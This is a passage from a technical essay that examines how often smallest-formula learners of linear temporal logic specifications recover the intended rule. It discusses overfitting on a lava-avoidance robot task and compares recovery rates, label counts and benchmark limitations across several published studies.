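But comm(1) doesn't record which leader node 1 chose. In a footnote, Neider and Gavran explain that they had to obscure some information to keep the learner from "stating the obvious", for example that node 1 committed to itself while node 2 committed to node 2. If the propositions had named the chosen leader, a formula as short as F(node 1 commits to node 1) might have separated the runs without giving the engineers any new information.

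The information the researchers removed was highly relevant to the labels, which mark disagreement about the leader, but it did not explain what had caused the disagreement, which is what they wanted to know. Nothing in the sample or the size measure distinguishes a cause from a restatement of the outcome. The researchers made that distinction themselves when they chose the 12 propositions, and the search for a small formula was then limited to those propositions. They acknowledge that the experiment took a lot of manual effort.

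The 40 traces are also weaker evidence than 40 separate runs would be. Using 20 orderings of each schedule helps when two unrelated messages could have arrived in either order, because a formula about their order is then unlikely to fit all 20. But all 20 share any peculiarities of their schedule, and there are only two schedules. Over 12 propositions, 8,508 formulas have four nodes or fewer. In the coin-toss model, 40 independent labels would leave practically no formulas that fit by chance, while two labels would leave about 2,100. The real figure must lie between these. The case for the learned formula therefore rests largely on the researchers understanding the protocol well enough to recognise the formula as a plausible cause.

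### Would a longer formula overfit more?

The usual reply to examples like these is that longer formulas would be worse. Gaglione and colleagues note that without a limit on size, a learner can always avoid mistakes on the sample. But a formula that does so by listing the examples grows with every positive trace, while the intended rule stays the same size. In the lava task, the learner's answers have 2, 4, 5, 5 and 6 nodes. More correct labels can't push the size above 6, because the intended formula has 6 nodes and will always fit. If a learner's answers keep getting longer with every batch of examples, something is probably wrong with the labels, the propositions or the operators.

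The defence works against formulas that record individual traces, but it helps much less in choosing between a formula with four nodes and one with six. The table below compares several formulas from the lava task with the person's verdict on all 64 traces of three moments. She would accept seven and reject 57. The mechanical method produced X X g ∧ ¬l from the original three examples, and this formula clearly overfits them.

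| Formula | Nodes | Unacceptable traces it accepts (of 57) | Acceptable traces it rejects (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F g | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| (¬l) U g | 4 | 35 | 0 |
| (G ¬l) U g | 5 | 28 | 0 |
| (¬l) U (G g) | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| X X g ∧ ¬l | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| F g ∧ G ¬l | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The overfitted formula makes the same number of mistakes of each kind as (¬l) U (G g), which was among the smallest consistent formulas after four examples. Of the two formulas with six nodes, one describes a single trace and the other is the intended task. Among the formulas that never reject an acceptable trace, the longer ones make fewer mistakes.

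These counts show that short formulas can overfit too, but they don't predict error rates on a real floor because they treat all three-moment traces alike. A formula overfits when it depends on features of the sample that won't hold elsewhere. In this sample, lava came only before the goal, and (¬l) U g depended on that, just as X X g ∧ ¬l depended on the robot arriving at the third moment.

The person wants a particular six-node formula, which makes no mistakes on any trace, but the learner passes over it for one with two fewer nodes. A typical six-node formula that fits three examples may well be worse than a typical four-node one, but that doesn't make this particular formula worse.

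The defence is most convincing when some labels are wrong. Raha and colleagues warn that a learner that must fit every label will often overfit a noisy sample, and limiting formula size while tolerating some errors can prevent this. But that is an argument against requiring consistency, so it doesn't support the smallest consistent formula either. Suppose the person mislabels the fifth lava example, ∅ {g} ∅, as negative. The formula (¬l) U (G g) then fits all six labels with only five nodes, and the learner may return it. This formula would require the robot to stay at the goal once it has finished moving. The intended formula now contradicts a label, and adding more correct examples can't make it consistent again.

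## How often the smallest formula matched the target in experiments

Coincidences like lava appearing only before the goal can mislead a smallest-formula learner, but single cases don't show how often this happens. To measure it, researchers choose a target formula, label traces with it, hide it from the learner and see what comes back. (In the leader-election study nobody knew the right formula beforehand, so there was nothing to compare the answer with.)

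Papers on formula learning report four different things under the heading of success:

- whether the learner found a consistent formula before it ran out of time;
- how large that formula was;
- how often it gave the right label on traces the learner hadn't seen;
- whether it was equivalent to the target.

Only equivalence is recovery. A formula can have exactly the target's size and mean something else, as F g and X g do.

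| Study | Finding a formula in time | Size | New labels | Equivalence to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neider and Gavran | Yes | Yes | No | A remark, but no rate |
| Gaglione and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fahim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No rate, but they print each answer beside its target |
| Roy and Huang | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, decided exactly |

Bathie and colleagues assembled the largest benchmark collection, which has over 15,000 tasks. They report that their tool is more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on over 70 per cent of the tasks, and that its formulas are as small or smaller on 98 per cent. Neither figure measures how often the tool's formula matched the target, since a smaller formula can be further from the target.

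### Random words labelled by a known formula

Neider and Gavran generated 192 samples from nine formulas in the catalogue of Dwyer and colleagues. Each sample had between 5 and 500 random traces, each specified by ten moments and labelled according to the chosen formula. The traces also included one proposition that the formula didn't mention, so the learner had an irrelevant fact to ignore. The smallest-formula learner often timed out on samples of more than about 200 traces.

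Neider and Gavran didn't report how often the smallest-formula learner's answer was equivalent to the formula that generated the sample. The closest result concerns their second, faster method, which runs the learner on small subsets of the sample and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. They noticed that one of the formulas learned from a subset was often the generating formula, and took this to suggest that small subsets already characterise the samples completely.

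The size of the trees supports the remark, although "often" isn't a rate. With one way of choosing subsets, each formula had to separate ten pairs of positive and negative words, and the finished trees averaged 1.06 questions. Every tree needs at least one question, so at least 93 per cent of the finished trees must have consisted of a single formula. That formula was fitted to at most 20 words and labelled the whole sample correctly. For the larger samples, this is good evidence that the formula could predict the labels of words it wasn't fitted to, but the smallest samples had fewer than 20 words, and 21 of the 192 runs timed out. A formula can also label 500 random words correctly without being equivalent to the target.

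The smallest formula is also much more likely to match the target when the examples are random words than when they are a few human demonstrations, because random words include behaviour that no demonstrator would show, such as reaching the goal and then walking onto lava. Of the 64 lava traces with three moments, (¬l) U g and the intended formula disagree on 35. If the person had labelled ten of these traces, chosen at random, instead of picking three, (¬l) U g would have fitted all ten labels only about 0.04 per cent of the time. Demonstrations of acceptable behaviour would never have ruled it out, however many she gave, because it accepts every acceptable trace.

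However, random words don't suit every target. A random word of ten moments has a 1 in 1,024 chance of satisfying "never p". Unless the generator balances the two labels, about 95 per cent of samples of 50 such words contain no positive example, so a formula that rejects every word fits them.

Gaglione and colleagues used a similar design with finite traces. They had 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces, and a noisy version of each with up to 5 per cent of the labels flipped. Their targets were nine patterns from the catalogue and three disjunctions, each with 2 to 19 distinct subformulas. With a limit of 900 seconds, the learner that had to fit every label timed out on 36 clean samples and 124 noisy ones. A learner that could misclassify up to a tenth of the traces timed out on 26 clean samples and 40 noisy ones.

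On the clean samples, the strict learner's formulas averaged 3.76 distinct subformulas and the tolerant learner's averaged 2.59, but these averages aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets of finished runs. Whenever the tolerant learner returned a smaller formula than the strict learner on the same clean sample, it failed to recover the target. This is because a formula smaller than the smallest consistent one must get at least one label wrong, while the target fits every label in a clean sample.

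### Asking about the traces on which formulas disagree

Roy and Huang measured recovery directly in 5,540 trials with different settings and random seeds. They used 36 targets, 20 for arbitrary traces over three propositions and 16 for simulated environments. One target, F a ∧ G ¬b, was the lava task with different letters. The targets for the office environment included both "get coffee and never touch a plant" and "touch no plant until you get coffee", the same pair of rules that the lava examples did not distinguish.

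A run proceeds as follows:

1. A simulated teacher, which holds the target, labels ten random traces.
2. The learner lists the formulas within a size limit that fit the labels and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is no such trace, the two are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
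4. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace. The label contradicts either the hypothesis or the rival, and the learner removes every listed formula that it contradicts. If the hypothesis goes, the rival replaces it.
5. The learner stops when it can't distinguish any remaining formula from its hypothesis.

The learner recovered the target in all 100 runs on arbitrary traces and all 80 in environments, regardless of the order in which it considered the rivals. The theorem guarantees this when the target is on the list, as it was in every run, so the number of labels needed is more informative. With rivals in order of size, the learner needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond the first ten for arbitrary traces and 2.5 in environments.

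The figure of 2.5 is probably too low. Roy and Huang get it by subtracting ten from an average total of 12.5, but some environment runs used only five labels in total. The initial samples in those runs must have contained fewer than ten different traces, presumably because random actions in a small world often produce the same trace twice.

For arbitrary traces, the cost grew with the size of the target (here a negated proposition counts as one node):

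| Target size | Runs | Mean labels (range) | Mean formulas generated | Halvings to reach one formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10.6 (10–13) | 200 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 15 | 11.4 (10–13) | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 35 | 15.7 (10–20) | 55,800 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 20 | 18.6 (14–22) | 536,000 | 19.0 |
| 7 | 20 | 20.9 (13–32) | 3,944,000 | 21.9 |

The largest search generated 5.1 million formulas. From size 5 upwards, the number of labels is close to the number of times the list of generated formulas must be halved to leave one. The coin-toss estimate in the previous section predicts about this many labels. The match is partly luck, since many of the formulas are equivalent and the learner doesn't have to narrow the list to one.

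### How often the first answer was right

The first hypothesis is the formula an ordinary smallest-formula learner would have returned from the ten random traces. Roy and Huang don't report how often it was already correct, but we can partly infer this from the table. If the ten traces were all different and a run ended with ten labels, the learner asked no further questions. That means every formula that fit the labels was equivalent to the first hypothesis, so the first hypothesis was correct.

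The means and ranges show that this happened in at least 8 and at most 31 of the 100 runs. It happened in six to eight of the ten runs with two-node targets, at least once each for targets of size 3 and size 5, and never for targets of size 6 or 7. The first hypothesis may have been right more often, because a learner with the right hypothesis still needs labels to rule out the alternatives. So the smallest formula was right in at least 8 per cent of runs, but the published figures don't give a useful upper limit.

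For the lava target, ten random traces are all negative about 32 per cent of the time if each length from one to six moments is equally likely. The always-false formula G X a then fits and is smaller than the target, so the first hypothesis is certain to be wrong.

In the pickup-and-delivery example, the user first accepts a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects a simultaneous pickup and delivery. The only formula of size 1 that fits these two labels is "no delivery at the first moment". The learner needed 18 more labels to reach the target, or 14 with the user's hint.

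### Stopping early

Comparing the hypothesis with every rival takes time, so Roy and Huang also tested a rule that compares it with only three rivals per round and stops if none of them leads to a question. The order of the rivals then matters a great deal:

| Rivals considered first | Recovered, arbitrary traces (of 100) | Recovered, environments (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 92 | 40 |
| Most similar to the hypothesis in behaviour | 64 | 40 |
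| Least similar in behaviour | 100 | 41 |
| Those whose test trace splits the list most evenly | 100 | 64 |

With the smallest rivals first, only 5 of the 35 office runs succeeded. The immediate cause of every failure was that none of the three rivals led to a question, although distinguishable formulas remained further down the list. The three could be other ways of writing the hypothesis, which are especially common in environments. So if someone checks a learner's first formula by asking for a few more short ones, agreement among them is weak reassurance.

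Recovering the target in an environment is also a weaker result than recovering it on arbitrary traces, because Roy and Huang count a run as successful if the answer and the target agree on every trace the environment can produce. In the taxi world, "the passenger is delivered" and "the passenger rides in the taxi and is then delivered" count as the same task because the taxi is the only way to travel. They would differ if the passenger could also walk. The learner returned the target formula itself, apart from differences in notation, in 85 of the 100 runs on arbitrary traces but only 30 of the 80 in environments.

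A learner can also find the right formula long before it can confirm it. Roy and Huang tested a SAT-based version on seven-node targets, with a size limit of nine or ten nodes. Only 2 of 16 runs finished within ten minutes, but all 16 had found a formula equivalent to the target by then. The runs spent the remaining time ruling out other encodings of formulas already checked.

### Hints in ordinary language

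Roy and Huang's learner can prompt for two kinds of hint. The first is the type of problem: something undesired happens, something required is missing, events come in the wrong order, a task is unfinished, or something happens too often or too rarely. Each type corresponds to a family of formulas. The second is a requirement, such as a delivery after every pickup. A language model, for instance, could translate the requirement into a formula.

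Correct hints helped modestly. When the learner used the type of problem to restrict its search, the average number of labels fell from 16.2 to 14.6 for arbitrary traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in environments. Stating a requirement, for targets that had a suitable one, reduced the average from 16.0 to 14.1 for arbitrary traces and from 13.7 to 11.9 in environments.

Wrong hints reduced recovery more when they restricted the search. A wrong problem type reduced it to 74 of 100 runs on arbitrary traces and 43 of 80 in environments, and a wrong requirement reduced it to 58 of 100 on arbitrary traces. The learner searches outside the restricted set only if no formula inside it fits the labels, so if one fits by coincidence, the learner returns that formula instead of the target.

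In one of these failures, the target was G F a and the learner returned F G a. The two formulas differ only on an empty trace, which Roy and Huang allow, so a user would never notice the difference.

The teacher in all these runs was a program that never mislabelled a trace, and Roy and Huang assumed that each hint was translated correctly. They leave human users and noisy labels to future work.

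As Roy and Huang describe it, the learner in Camacho and McIlraith's *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (2019) repeatedly finds the smallest formula that fits the examples and asks an oracle whether it is equivalent to the target. If it isn't, the oracle supplies a trace that shows the difference. The learner can finish only by recovering the target, so its success rate would be weak evidence of how often the smallest formula matches the target. The number of counterexamples would be better evidence, because the oracle supplies one each time the smallest consistent formula is wrong.

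Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, start from one example trace and a description of a robot's task. Their learner computes a small set of candidate formulas, and the user judges behaviours that distinguish them. Roy and Huang point out that this set may not include the target, in which case choosing among the candidates cannot recover the intended task.

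### Recordings with errors

Fahim and colleagues corrupted recordings to imitate sensor faults and compared three learners in ten tests. They print all 30 results next to the targets, and none is equivalent to its target.

The learners missed some very simple targets. For F a, all three learners returned a, which requires a at the first moment. For G ¬a, an existing learner returned the opposite, G a, and the other two returned ¬a. The closest misses were on F b → (a U b), which means that if b ever happens, a holds until then. Two learners returned a U b, which is three nodes shorter and wrong only on traces where b never happens.

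Fahim and colleagues claim only that their method recovers parts of the targets, and the printed formulas support that. The tests also show that when a learner is allowed to misclassify 14 to 25 per cent of corrupted traces, the shortest formula can leave out most of a rule, even one with only two or three nodes.

### Short targets

In all these studies, a researcher wrote the target formulas in the learner's own language, and most of them are short. This favours a learner that prefers short formulas, because a short target has few shorter alternatives. With two propositions and the usual eight operators, only two formulas are shorter than F g, while 2,682 are shorter than the intended lava formula.

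Roy and Huang's targets have between two and seven nodes. They also give the learner a size limit one node above the target's size, which effectively gives away the size to within one node. They acknowledge this as a limitation. Six of Neider and Gavran's nine targets have six tree nodes or fewer. They took their patterns from a survey of real specifications, which is better than inventing short formulas, but the survey also contains much longer rules.

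Their longest target, with 13 nodes, seems to have a misplaced bracket. In the catalogue, the corresponding rule applies whenever q holds and r doesn't. The benchmark version, G(q ∧ (¬r → (¬r U (p ∧ ¬r)))), instead requires q to hold at every moment. Gaglione and colleagues use the same formula. A learner that recovered it would have matched the target, but not a requirement that an engineer is likely to want.

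Testing longer targets would mainly require more computing. In Roy and Huang's results, going from six nodes to seven added about two labels but multiplied the number of generated formulas by more than seven. The prohibition "never p between q and r" has 11 nodes by their count. If the trend continued, the learner would need only about nine more labels than for a seven-node target, but would have to generate roughly 3,000 times as many formulas, around 12 billion. A run with 31.4 million formulas took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.
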